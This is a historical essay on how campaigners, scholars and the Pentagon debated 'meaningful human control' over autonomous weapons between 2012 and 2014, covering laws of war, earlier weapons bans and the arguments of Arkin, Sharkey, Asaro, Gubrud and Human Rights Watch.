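# How campaigners against killer robots coined "meaningful human control", 2012–2014

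## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and disarmament campaigns before 2012

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation (NGO), put it forward in April 2013 to demand that governments keep every individual attack under human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, launched in London the same week, and states took up the subject at the United Nations in May 2014. They still disagree about what the phrase requires.

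Campaigners drew much of the idea of "meaningful human control" from rules of war that diplomats had settled by 1977 and from habits that NGOs had formed during two decades of campaigning against landmines and cluster bombs.

### How a weapon selects its own target

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This selection involves less thought than the word can suggest. Richard Moyes, the managing director of Article 36, described the process to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). A commander puts the weapon into operation in some area. Its sensors scan the area, and software compares the readings with a stored target profile, such as the radar signature of a missile. When a reading matches the profile, the weapon fires. The commander chooses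 the weapon and the area, but the match determines exactly where and when the weapon strikes, and the commander may know neither in advance.

Navies have owned such weapons for decades. Phalanx is an American gun that defends ships against incoming missiles and aircraft, and the aircraft carrier USS Coral Sea received the first one in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's public fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate and track a target, fire at it, and check whether it has been destroyed. The gun is automated because a missile travelling at roughly the speed of sound covers its last two kilometres in six seconds, which leaves a sailor very little time to spot it, identify it and approve a shot.

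Few campaigners object to Phalanx, a gun that has been on warships since 1980. Noel Sharkey, a British professor of robotics, told the House of Lords committee that such defensive systems have sometimes gone wrong, but that armed forces need the protection. Moyes told the same hearing that missile defences work in the way he had described and that he did not want to ban them, because their users keep them under effective control. This makes a prohibition difficult to draft, because a definition broad enough to cover future killer robots will probably also cover Phalanx.

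The Reaper, an American armed drone, looks much more like a killer robot but is not one, because a person decides what to strike and releases the weapon. Its crew, a pilot and a sensor operator, watch video from the aircraft over a satellite link, in a ground station that may be on another continent. Human Rights Watch, in *Shaking the Foundations* (2014), describes fully autonomous weapons as the step beyond such remotely controlled drones. People often confused the two subjects before the end of 2012, as a commentary on the blog Duck of Minerva observed, and some still do.

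Military writers sort these cases by the position of the human relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must command each use of force, as with the Reaper. The South Korean sentry robot on the border with North Korea also fits this category as Human Rights Watch described it in 2014, because it could identify and shoot people but a human had to order it to fire. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself unless the person watching it overrides it. A standard example is Phalanx in its automatic mode, with a sailor at the console who can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody has any part in the attack after activation. An example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar matching its profile, provided that the people who launched it cannot call it off.

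Weapons with a human "on the loop" are the hardest to classify. A sailor with six seconds to act can override the gun in principle, but may not have time to do so. Human Rights Watch therefore also counts a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision is too limited to matter. The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on its mode. Moyes said in 2023 that sentry guns on the Korean border could target people autonomously, although nobody was using them in that mode.

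### What the law of war already required

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, has rules about attacks and new weapons but none about whether a human must be "in the loop". The most important modern text for these rules is Additional Protocol I, which states added to the Geneva Conventions in 1977.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones, and to attack only combatants and military objects. Attackers often cannot tell from appearance alone who is a lawful target. A shepherd with a rifle may be a civilian, and a soldier who is surrendering is no longer a lawful target even with a rifle at his feet. Moyes told the House of Lords committee that whether the law permits an attack on a particular person depends on context, and that carrying a gun does not by itself make someone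 a target.

Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. At the hearing, Sharkey raised the case of an army that puts an air-defence radar on the roof of a hospital. The radar is a military object, and a munition that homes on radar signals would register a perfect match. But the signal carries no information about the patients underneath, and there is no agreed formula for weighing them against the radar.

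Under the Martens Clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The International Court of Justice relied on it in 1996 when considering nuclear weapons, which no treaty then banned everywhere. Some lawyers think that public conscience alone can make a weapon unlawful, while others read the clause as a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies.

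Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Before a defence ministry issues a newly bought laser rifle to troops, for instance, it must find out whether the rifle would permanently blind people. Each state carries out its own reviews, and the article does not require it to publish them. The United States never ratified the Protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy. The NGO Article 36 took its name from this provision.

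All these rules assume that someone is making judgements. The 1977 drafters did not specify that a human must make them, presumably because they could not imagine an alternative. Once campaigners began to ask for human control, one of the main disputes was whether the law already implied this requirement or states would have to add it.

### The CCW and the landmine and cluster munition bans

States can also regulate a weapon by treaty, and the UN has a standing forum for this, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its framework convention holds the technical provisions, and separate protocols hold the rules on particular weapons. When it entered into force in December 1983, it covered incendiary weapons, mines and booby-traps, and weapons that injure through very small fragments, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)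 At a Glance*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva institution that promotes IHL and assists victims of war, stresses in its fact sheet *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2023) that states can expand the convention as new weapons appear. This made the CCW an obvious place for talks on autonomous weapons, which began there in 2014.

The CCW works by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026) explain in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* that consensus means the absence of a formal objection, not unanimity, so a state can let a text pass even if it dislikes parts of it. But a single objection can block the text. The rule has encouraged militarily significant states to take part because other states can't outvote them, and it has made progress difficult for the same reason.

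The landmine campaign ran into this problem in the mid-1990s. An anti-personnel mine explodes under whoever steps on it, soldier or child, and can lie in the ground for years after a war ends. In 1992 six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, and groups that cleared mines or treated the injured supplied much of the evidence. The outcry helped bring about the first Review Conference of the CCW, which opened in Vienna in September 1995 to tighten the protocol on mines. Negotiations on the protocol broke down there, and the amended text that states finally agreed on in 1996 restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them.

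Governments that wanted a ban then pursued it outside the CCW. Canada invited them to a conference in Ottawa, and Norway convened the formal negotiations in Oslo on 1 September 1997. Ebo and Prizeman note that the draft rules of procedure for Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to decide an issue when consensus proved impossible, so a single state could no longer block the treaty. States signed it in Ottawa that December, and the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

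Efforts to ban cluster munitions followed a similar course ten years later. These bombs, shells or rockets scatter many small explosives over a wide area, and those that fail to explode then act much like mines. Talks in the CCW dragged on, and in 2007 Norway gathered a group of like-minded governments, which worked alongside the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of NGOs. States signed the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Oslo in December 2008.

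The method's obvious weakness was that the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so some of the largest military powers had accepted no new obligation. Campaigners answered that a ban stigmatizes a weapon, and that the stigma also affects states outside the treaty. That is plausible for landmines but hard to prove, since a government that stops using a weapon may have other reasons.

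In the mine negotiations, campaigners had also faced the argument that technology could make a weapon acceptable. Moyes told the House of Lords committee that some participants had proposed adding technology to mines for this purpose, and that the treaty banned anti-personnel mines all the same. Campaigners who had been through that discussion were unlikely to be much moved when told that better software would make a killer robot safe.

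### Blinding lasers and the idea of a pre-emptive ban

Both treaties came after the weapons were already in factories, stockpiles and military doctrine, and after people had been losing limbs for decades. A pre-emptive ban, which prohibits a weapon before armed forces field it, would avoid this. The Vienna conference that had failed on landmines set the precedent on 13 October 1995, when it adopted a protocol on blinding laser weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, calls it the first prohibition of a weapon before battlefield use since 1868, when states renounced small explosive bullets. She was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, which had worked hard for the protocol, so hers is an insider's account.

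Banning blinding laser weapons took nine years, starting in 1986, when Sweden and Switzerland proposed at an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Most governments knew nothing about the subject and thought such weapons were science fiction. The International Committee of the Red Cross held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Opponents of regulation argued that it was better to be blinded than killed, so one meeting examined how different battlefield disabilities affect people. The experts could not agree on whether existing law already prohibited blinding by laser, but a large majority of them recommended a specific rule.

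In January 1995, at the last preparatory meeting, the United States was the only state to oppose having a protocol on blinding lasers at all. The conference looked likely to require consensus, so this opposition could have blocked the protocol. In May the Arms Project of Human Rights Watch published a report on American laser programmes, and in July 51 members of the US Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense supporting a ban. On 1 September the Pentagon announced that it prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness" and supported negotiations. The conference adopted the protocol six weeks later.

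Blinding laser weapons existed by then. A Chinese company, Norinco, had marketed a portable laser at an arms fair that spring, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these products helped the ban, because governments could no longer treat the matter as remote.

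The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of blinding lasers, but not their production. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four refused, arguing that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Armies also kept the lasers they used to measure range and mark targets. Much of the negotiation was about the word "specifically", which the French delegation took to mean "exclusively" and the American delegation did not. The ICRC eventually persuaded delegates to write the intended meaning into the text.

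The laser protocol is a useful but limited precedent for autonomous weapons. States showed that they would outlaw a weapon before using it in battle. But a blinding laser is a single type of device, and armies could give it up while keeping every other laser they relied on. Engineers can build autonomy into almost any weapon, and some armed forces expect to depend on it.

Landmines gave the campaigners another reason to move early. Moyes told the House of Lords committee that landmines and autonomous weapons both apply force to people without anyone deciding to attack a specific person, and that both risk leaving civilians to keep themselves out of the danger zone. He argued that society should draw a line before armed forces adopt autonomous weapons, because it is harder to pull back once they have invested in them. But moving early meant that a campaign against killer robots would have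 to argue from prediction, without the injured people that the landmine campaign could show governments.

### The organisations

Human Rights Watch, based in New York, investigates abuses around the world and had worked on all three bans. When it turned to autonomous weapons, the Duck of Minerva commentary predicted that it would bring in many of its old partners from the landmine and cluster munition campaigns. Article 36, which works on weapons policy and law, came from the same community. Moyes had cleared landmines and unexploded ordnance before he turned to writing rules about weapons.

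The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) is a group of scientists and scholars that began in 2009. Sharkey, who had been warning about autonomous weapons in the British press since 2007, later chaired it. Despite the similar initials, it has no connection to the ICRC, which dates from 1863 and has a formal role under the Geneva Conventions. ICRAC has no official standing, and its influence has rested on its members' knowledge of robots, war and law.

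## Scientists and campaigners call for human control, 2009–2012

Campaigners asked for human control over robotic weapons before ICRAC existed. In March 2008 Landmine Action, an anti-landmine group in London, began campaigning against military robots that decide on their own when to kill. It wanted a treaty like the one that had outlawed landmines, according to Oneindia's *Anti-landmine campaigners to protest against "war robots"* (2008), which relayed a New Scientist report. Engadget's *British group campaigns against autonomous death-bots* reported at the time that the group's spokesman, Richard Moyes (later of Article 36), wanted "humans, not sensors" to make targeting decisions.

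### ICRAC's two statements

ICRAC's founders, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow, were more cautious when they met in Sheffield in September 2009. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for an urgent discussion of arms control for military robots and proposed five subjects for it. One was a ban on armed autonomous systems. The founders proposed only that the discussion should consider this ban, although they commented that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The other subjects were the risk that robots would make wars easier to start, limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons, and a ban on robot weapons in space.

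The language became stronger a year later. Experts met in Berlin on 20–22 September 2010 for a workshop listed on *Arms Control for Robots* (2010), a page by the German peace research foundation Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung. A majority of them endorsed what became known as the Berlin Statement, which declared that no machine should "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in war. At least one human being had to be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision. In 2009 the founders had mentioned only killing people, but the Berlin participants also meant injuring or incapacitating someone, starting a fight between military units, and starting a war. They still asked for a discussion, but now said it should lead to a prohibition on armed autonomous robots and to restrictions on the range, payload, number, endurance and minimum size of remotely controlled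 ones.

In a footnote they allowed exceptions where armed forces had long used automation, or where there was a compelling case that people needed it for protection from an immediate threat. Phalanx would probably qualify on both counts. But they rejected the argument that robots must make their own decisions about violence to defend themselves or to win. They welcomed the possibility that the rule would make armed robots less effective in combat, because this might help prevent "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war.

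The bolder Berlin statement had less support than ICRAC's mission statement, which every ICRAC member had endorsed. The Berlin participants disagreed about the wording and about the underlying ethics and strategy, and some could not vote because of where they worked. Twenty-one of them signed it. ICRAC's website dates the endorsement to October 2010, but an excerpt was already online on 25 September in Moral Machines' *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010). ICRAC did not revise its mission statement to call for a treaty ban until July 2014, when Sauer announced the change in *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014).

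### Arkin's case for robots that obey the law

The Berlin participants did not explain what should happen if a machine made better decisions than soldiers. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who had some funding from the US Army, had raised that possibility at a symposium in Sanremo in 2004 (Amoroso and Tamburrini, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, 2020).

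Arkin's argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) starts from how badly people behave in war. He cited a survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's office. About a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it was not necessary. About 17% thought that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops who were angry, or who had lost a member of their team, were more likely to break the rules.

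Arkin argued that a robot need not share these failings. It feels no anger and doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain, where a frightened soldier might shoot. It could carry better sensors than human eyes and combine information from more sources faster. It might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to ignore evidence that contradicts what they expect, which may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some of them. Arkin expected such a robot to be imperfect but to break the law less often than people do.

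The survey supports Arkin's claims about soldiers, but it can't support his claims about robots, since nobody had such a robot to compare them with. Arkin listed basic parts that were still missing, including a way to turn treaties into something a machine can apply, software that can tell combatants from noncombatants, and a clear assignment of responsibility. Calmness would also prevent only some war crimes. His list of reasons why civilians die in war includes genocide and the calculation that killing them will help to win. People in charge usually make those decisions, and a calm robot would carry them out unless its builders had enabled it to refuse an order.

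### Sharkey on what robots cannot do

Sharkey (2012) replied to Arkin in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, published in the summer 2012 issue of the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He argued that robots cannot comply with the rule of distinction, for three reasons. First, their cameras and heat sensors may show that something is human but little else, and British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting up their hoods. Second, robots have no usable definition of a civilian. A computer can follow only a procedure that someone has written out in full, and Additional Protocol I defines a civilian merely as a person who is not a combatant. Third, robots lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what they detect. Sharkey suspected that no computer could do this at a human level, though he conceded in a footnote that some unforeseen event might change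 his mind.

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to choose and aim a munition so that it does the least harm, and the US military already had software for this, called bugsplat. In his example, choosing the right munition for an attack near a school with 200 children might mean that fifty die instead of all 200. The hard problem is to decide whether to attack at all, which requires weighing those fifty lives against the military advantage. Sharkey held that a human commander must make this decision and be accountable for it. He added that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for a robot's mistake, because the fault might lie with the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the officials who decided to deploy it.

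Much of the article is about language, which Sharkey thought was hiding these gaps from lawyers and politicians. He borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had complained that researchers name parts of their programs after what they hope the programs will do. A programmer who labels a routine "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands. McDermott suggested labelling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that.

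Sharkey's main example was the "guilt" in Arkin's design for an ethical robot. The robot stores a single number, V_guilt, which goes up with each perceived ethical violation, and it relies on people to tell it about these. The rule is:

IF V_guilt > Max_guilt THEN P_l-ethical = ∅

When the robot's guilt value passes a fixed threshold, Max_guilt, the set of lethal actions open to it, P_l-ethical, becomes empty and the robot stops firing. Sharkey compared this to a thermostat turning off the heating at a certain temperature. He argued that if Arkin had called his variable a "weapons disabler", nobody would have imagined a machine aware of its responsibilities. Sharkey also criticized a Pentagon official's remark that robots don't get hungry and aren't afraid, saying the same was true of a landmine and of his washing machine.

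This criticism convincingly shows that a robot with a guilt variable does not feel guilty, but Sharkey needed to prove more than that. Arkin can drop the word and predict that some future machine will kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation, and only evidence about the machine can settle whether he is right. Sharkey's evidence came from the robots of 2012. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and software that learns from examples does not need a written definition of a civilian, although somebody still has to decide which examples are civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini still thought in 2020 that robots were unlikely to acquire the necessary judgement in the near future. Even so, poor sensors are a reason to keep a weapon out of service only until the sensors improve. The hard proportionality problem and the lack of accountability are stronger grounds for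 the permanent ban Sharkey wanted.

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin described the ban that campaigners had called for as premature, but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He saw no fundamental scientific barrier to robots that outperform soldiers, though he expected them "not soon and not easily" and only in narrow military situations. He and Sharkey therefore disagreed more about whether to rule out future robots than about existing ones.

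Sharkey argued that legal reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I and talks in the CCW might both come too late, because a robot is not a weapon until somebody arms it. Arming it would be fairly simple once the rest of the technology existed, as the United States had shown with the Predator drone in 2001. He thought the best hope was a campaign by a coalition of NGOs, like the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions.

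### Asaro on the human judgement already in the law

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, published in the same issue of the journal, Asaro (2012) looked for an objection that better technology could not remove. He argued that whether or not machines could make acceptable decisions about life and death, they ought not to make them, because IHL already implicitly requires human judgement.

Asaro's argument starts with how soldiers apply the law. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. A soldier who sees a man digging beside a road has to work out whether the man is burying a bomb or repairing a drain, and on whose behalf. Asaro pointed out that the ICRC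 calls its criteria guidance, not rules, because they help a person to interpret a situation. Computers had beaten grandmasters at chess, but the rules of chess can be applied without this kind of interpretation.

Asaro also based an argument on the chain of command. Officers delegate the authority to use force all the way down to a private, but at each level a responsible human being takes it on, and whoever delegates it has a duty to supervise. Asaro argued that a machine cannot be responsible, so nobody can delegate this authority to it. He compared this to the courts, where people have a right to question a rule and how it applies to them, and to have a human being consider the answer. He thought a computer could not acceptably replace the judge, however accurate it was. He similarly replied to Arkin that if a machine ever became better than soldiers at telling combatants from civilians,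 armed forces should use it to advise the soldiers.

Asaro realised that putting a person in the loop would not be enough. An army could sit a poorly trained operator in front of a list of targets and have him press a button to approve each one. Without time or information, he might be no better than an automaton. The person must have time, information and suitable training, and must answer for the decision. In 2012, Asaro wrote that a human being needs to be "meaningfully involved" in deciding whether to use lethal force in each case, which is close to Article 36's later phrase in wording and substance.

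It is doubtful that the law contains this requirement. The drafters took human judgement for granted, but that alone does not make it compulsory. Asaro wanted states to codify the requirement in a treaty, which suggests he did not expect all of them to find it in the existing texts. His standard is also very demanding. He asked for an informed decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, yet an artillery crew shelling a position may know little about who is there.

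Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two law professors who opposed a ban, thought that the moral objection to taking humans out of the decision rested on a principle one either accepts or does not. Asaro thought he had already answered this by finding the principle within international humanitarian law. Anderson and Waxman also assumed that autonomous weapons would arrive anyway, in small steps. Asaro replied that no technology is inevitable, and that a series of tolerable small steps can end in a result nobody would have accepted at the start. He saw this as a reason to set a boundary early.

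### Gubrud's new principle

Mark Gubrud, who had presented the first version of the Berlin Statement, thought existing law was the wrong foundation for a ban. He argued this in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (Gubrud, 2012), posted on ICRAC's website on 19 November 2012 as a personal view that the organisation had not endorsed.

Asaro first considered distinction. Soldiers misjudge figures in smoke or shadow, and the law does not expect perfection from them, so it can hardly expect it from machines. The Protocol also places the duty to distinguish on the "Parties to the conflict", which normally means states. A commander who knows a weapon's limits might fulfil that duty when deciding where to use it. This is a problem for Asaro, because the human judgement the law requires could then come before launch, with no separate judgement about each target. Proportionality did not support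 his argument either, because commanders have little except examples and precedents to help them decide what is "excessive", and a programmer could put those in a database.

Much also depends on which weapon would be used instead. A robot that recognises armed people may be safer for a family in a building than a 500-pound bomb dropped on it. A remotely controlled robot might be safer still, but communication links fail, and a very small robot may not be able to send its operator a clear enough picture. Gubrud also imagined a missile that turns away when it detects people near its target. Such a missile would save lives, but it would also, in effect, decide whether to kill.

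Gubrud used the Convention on Cluster Munitions to show where an argument based on harm to civilians leads. States exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms, designed to engage a single target and able to destroy or deactivate itself, because these weapons endanger civilians less. By the same logic, Gubrud wrote, it would be hard to object to giving them even more sophisticated means of deciding when to fire. Concern about harm to civilians would then call for regulation and caution until the technology was good enough.

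He therefore proposed declaring a new principle, arguing that nobody had needed one until machines could plausibly make lethal decisions. He recalled calling it the "Principle of Human Control" in 2010, although that name does not appear in the published Berlin Statement. In his 2012 version, any use of violent force against a person, or to oppose a person's will, must be "fully under human control", and only a human may decide to begin it. At least one person must be accountable for each decision to use force against a particular person or object at a particular time and place. A commander could not meet this requirement by authorising a weapon to attack whatever it found within a certain area and period.

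Gubrud's deeper fear was that people would no longer be able to stop wars. Wars have ended when people decided they had had enough, and he doubted that anyone would program a machine to make that decision. He also expected an arms race in which countries' autonomous weapons would confront each other, and engineers on each side would be unable to test how their weapons would interact with the other side's.

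He still made an exception for defensive guns such as Phalanx, remarking in passing that events move too fast for "meaningful human control" when they are used. The guns would have to stay off until there was warning of an attack, fire only at incoming weapons, and remain under continuous human supervision.

Better sensors would not undermine Gubrud's principle, but a government that does not share it has no reason to obey it. He wrote, from impression rather than survey data, that almost everyone who considered machines deciding to kill found the idea abhorrent, and he hoped this revulsion would drive a campaign. The Martens Clause might give that revulsion legal weight, but only on its broader reading. The exception for Phalanx is also awkward, because Arkin can ask why saving civilians' lives does not justify automatic fire if saving sailors' lives does. Gubrud answered that every line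 has unclear cases near it and that what matters is to draw one. Treaties do work this way, but his answer won't persuade anyone who thinks this particular line would lead to more deaths.

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow examined the related claim that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. He found the theory behind it weaker than critics had sometimes maintained, but strong enough to support a prohibition.

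### Article 36's call for a ban, March 2012

Article 36 had published its own call for a ban before the articles by Sharkey, Asaro and Gubrud appeared. Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes made the call in *Ban autonomous armed robots*, which Asaro's footnotes date to 5 March 2012. They credited ICRAC's founders with urging governments to act but based their case on landmines, as Moyes had in 2008.

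A landmine and a fully autonomous weapon both respond to a signal with force. The mine's signal is the pressure of a foot, and the robot's may be a shape on an infrared sensor. Bolton and colleagues objected to the automatic violent response itself, which they called "killing by machine". They did not think it mattered whether the device moves or how complex it is.

The landmine comparison was useful to campaigners because most states had already banned anti-personnel mines, and it did not require any prediction about artificial intelligence. But people condemned mines largely because they kill indiscriminately and outlast the war. A robot with good sensors and a short battery life might do neither. Anyone who objects to that robot as well has to believe that an automatic decision to kill is wrong however accurate it is. The landmine comparison does not show this, and Asaro and Gubrud were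 trying to provide an argument that did.

Bolton and colleagues drew their "red line" at fully autonomous targeting. They did not oppose military robots in general, because a bigger role for robots in war seemed unstoppable to them. They wanted the line to apply to every kind of weapon, from anti-vehicle mines, which were still legal, to the most complex systems under development. They argued that machines should not decide to kill or injure, and that humans should distinguish soldiers from civilians even if they sometimes did it imperfectly. Arkin would have called this a decision to accept avoidable deaths. Bolton and colleagues acknowledged only one difficulty, missile defence, where they thought automation might need separate consideration.

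Bolton and colleagues did not use the words "meaningful human control" in the text or specify what a person must know or do before a decision counts as human. Asaro's operator, who approves targets from a list as fast as they appear, might therefore have satisfied them.

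## November 2012: the Human Rights Watch report and the Pentagon directive

On 19 November 2012, the day Gubrud's post appeared on ICRAC's website, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. Two days later the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). The directive runs to fifteen pages and assigns duties to offices across the department, which is too much to draft and clear in two days, so it can't have been a reply to the report. But the timing gave campaigners a government text to argue with from the start, and Article 36 responded to both documents the following April.

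### The case for a ban

In its press release, Human Rights Watch (2012) called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons pre-emptively because of the danger to civilians. Its report, *Losing Humanity*, called on states to adopt a treaty banning the development, production and use of these weapons, and to pass national laws to the same effect. Most of the 50-page report argues that such weapons could not obey international humanitarian law and would have no equivalent of the conscience and fear of punishment that restrain soldiers.

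Human Rights Watch began with distinction and largely agreed with Sharkey that robots could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially where fighters wear no uniform. It put more weight than he had on reading people's intentions. In one example, two children play with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. A soldier would probably understand the scene, but a robot might register two armed people and a third running towards it.

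Human Rights Watch stressed that the legal test of proportionality is what a reasonable commander would have decided in the circumstances, and that circumstances change quickly. A truck full of ammunition may be a lawful target on an empty road but an unlawful one a minute later, when a school bus pulls up beside it. Human Rights Watch doubted that programmers could foresee enough of these situations, or that a machine could reproduce the human judgement involved, since the test requires more than comparing quantities.

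Military necessity permits only the force that an army needs to defeat its enemy, and only if the law does not otherwise forbid it. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a robot sentry that has shot an intruder once. The intruder may be dying, lightly wounded or pretending, and a robot that cannot tell which might shoot him again for no reason. This is a real problem, but it mostly repeats the problem of distinction, because the law already protects a wounded man who has stopped fighting. Many lawyers do not treat necessity as a separate test for each attack.

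Human Rights Watch was more tentative about the Martens Clause, arguing only that the weapons might violate it because many people find the idea of them shocking. As with Gubrud's principle, the strength of this argument depends on whether public conscience alone can outlaw a weapon.

The remaining objections were not strictly legal. Human Rights Watch argued that compassion sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians, and that a dictator with robots would not have to fear that his troops would refuse to fire on their own people. Arkin had counted the absence of emotion as an advantage. Both can be right, since a robot without emotions would feel neither panic nor pity, but the dictator is the harder case for Arkin because a robot that follows orders perfectly would also carry out abusive ones.

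Human Rights Watch also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they could send machines instead of soldiers, and that civilians would then bear more of the burden of war. This may be true, but the objection applies equally to remotely controlled drones, which Human Rights Watch was not proposing to ban.

The report's last objection was that nobody could be held to account for a robot's unlawful attack. A commander is criminally responsible for his subordinates' crimes only if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. He may be unable to foresee a robot's attack or stop it in time, and the programmer may not have foreseen it either. Punishing the robot would be pointless. Victims could in theory sue the manufacturer, but a family in a war zone is unlikely to win a product liability case in a foreign court. Human Rights Watch concluded that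 these obstacles would weaken the law's power to deter future violations.

The gap is probably narrower than this suggests. A commander who sends a weapon he knows is unreliable into a crowded town is culpable for that decision, whatever the weapon then does. The hard case is a weapon that passed all its tests and then did something nobody expected. Armies already face a version of this problem when a guided bomb malfunctions, although a weapon that chooses its own targets has many more opportunities to behave unexpectedly.

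### When supervision is too limited to matter

The definition in *Losing Humanity* mattered more to the later debate than any of these arguments. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the human was out of the loop, or if the human was on the loop but supervised it so little that they might as well not have been there. In a footnote, it cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, to argue against relying on an operator who is merely a "rubber stamp".

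Suppose an army buys two identical guns, each with a button that lets an operator cancel an attack. One operator watches a single gun, has a clear picture of the target and gets a minute to decide. The other watches twelve guns on one screen and gets two seconds. Both operators are on the loop, but under the Human Rights Watch definition the overloaded operator's gun is probably a killer robot and the other is not. Applying the definition means asking how much time the operator has, what he can see, and whether he can realistically overrule the machine. The scope of the proposed ban therefore already depended on the quality of human control, five months before Article 36 put forward its phrase.

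Human Rights Watch did not explain how limited is too limited, and gave no minimum time or list of what an operator must know. In the press release, its arms director, Steve Goose, argued for the ban by saying that human control of robotic warfare was essential to minimising civilian deaths. In its recommendations, Human Rights Watch asked states to prohibit a kind of weapon but did not ask them to accept an obligation to keep attacks under human control. By May 2014, it had included the idea in its description of the weapons, which would select and fire on targets "without meaningful human involvement" (Human Rights Watch, 2014).

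The definition is also hard to apply to Phalanx, because its operator may have too little time to override it. Human Rights Watch put such guns in a separate category, "automatic weapons defense systems", because they respond in a preset way to a narrow kind of threat. The distinction is sensible, but it is one of degree, and it allowed Human Rights Watch to maintain that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Under the Pentagon's definition, they already existed.

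### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known by its number, 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" by itself. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Phalanx therefore qualifies, so autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon defined them, already existed.

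The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that a human operator has selected. Software may find, track and rank possible targets, alert the operator to them and time the shot, provided that "human control is retained" over the choice of targets. The words "human control" appear only in this definition, not in the general policy.

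The category also includes some missiles that lock on to a target after launch. The crew fires such a missile towards a place where it expects the target to be. The missile's seeker switches on later, and the missile attacks what the seeker detects there. The department counts the missile as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the intended targets are in the seeker's view at that moment. The crew chooses the target by carefully choosing the place and time. If a bus of similar size drives into view, the seeker may not be able to distinguish it from the target.

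The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unarmed vehicles and cyber operations. The exclusion of mines would have disappointed Bolton and colleagues, whose case against autonomous weapons started from landmines.

Under the directive's central rule, the design of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must let the people who command or operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The glossary does not define "appropriate levels". This rule covers design, while a separate paragraph requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Neither provision obliges anyone to make a judgement about each target or attack.

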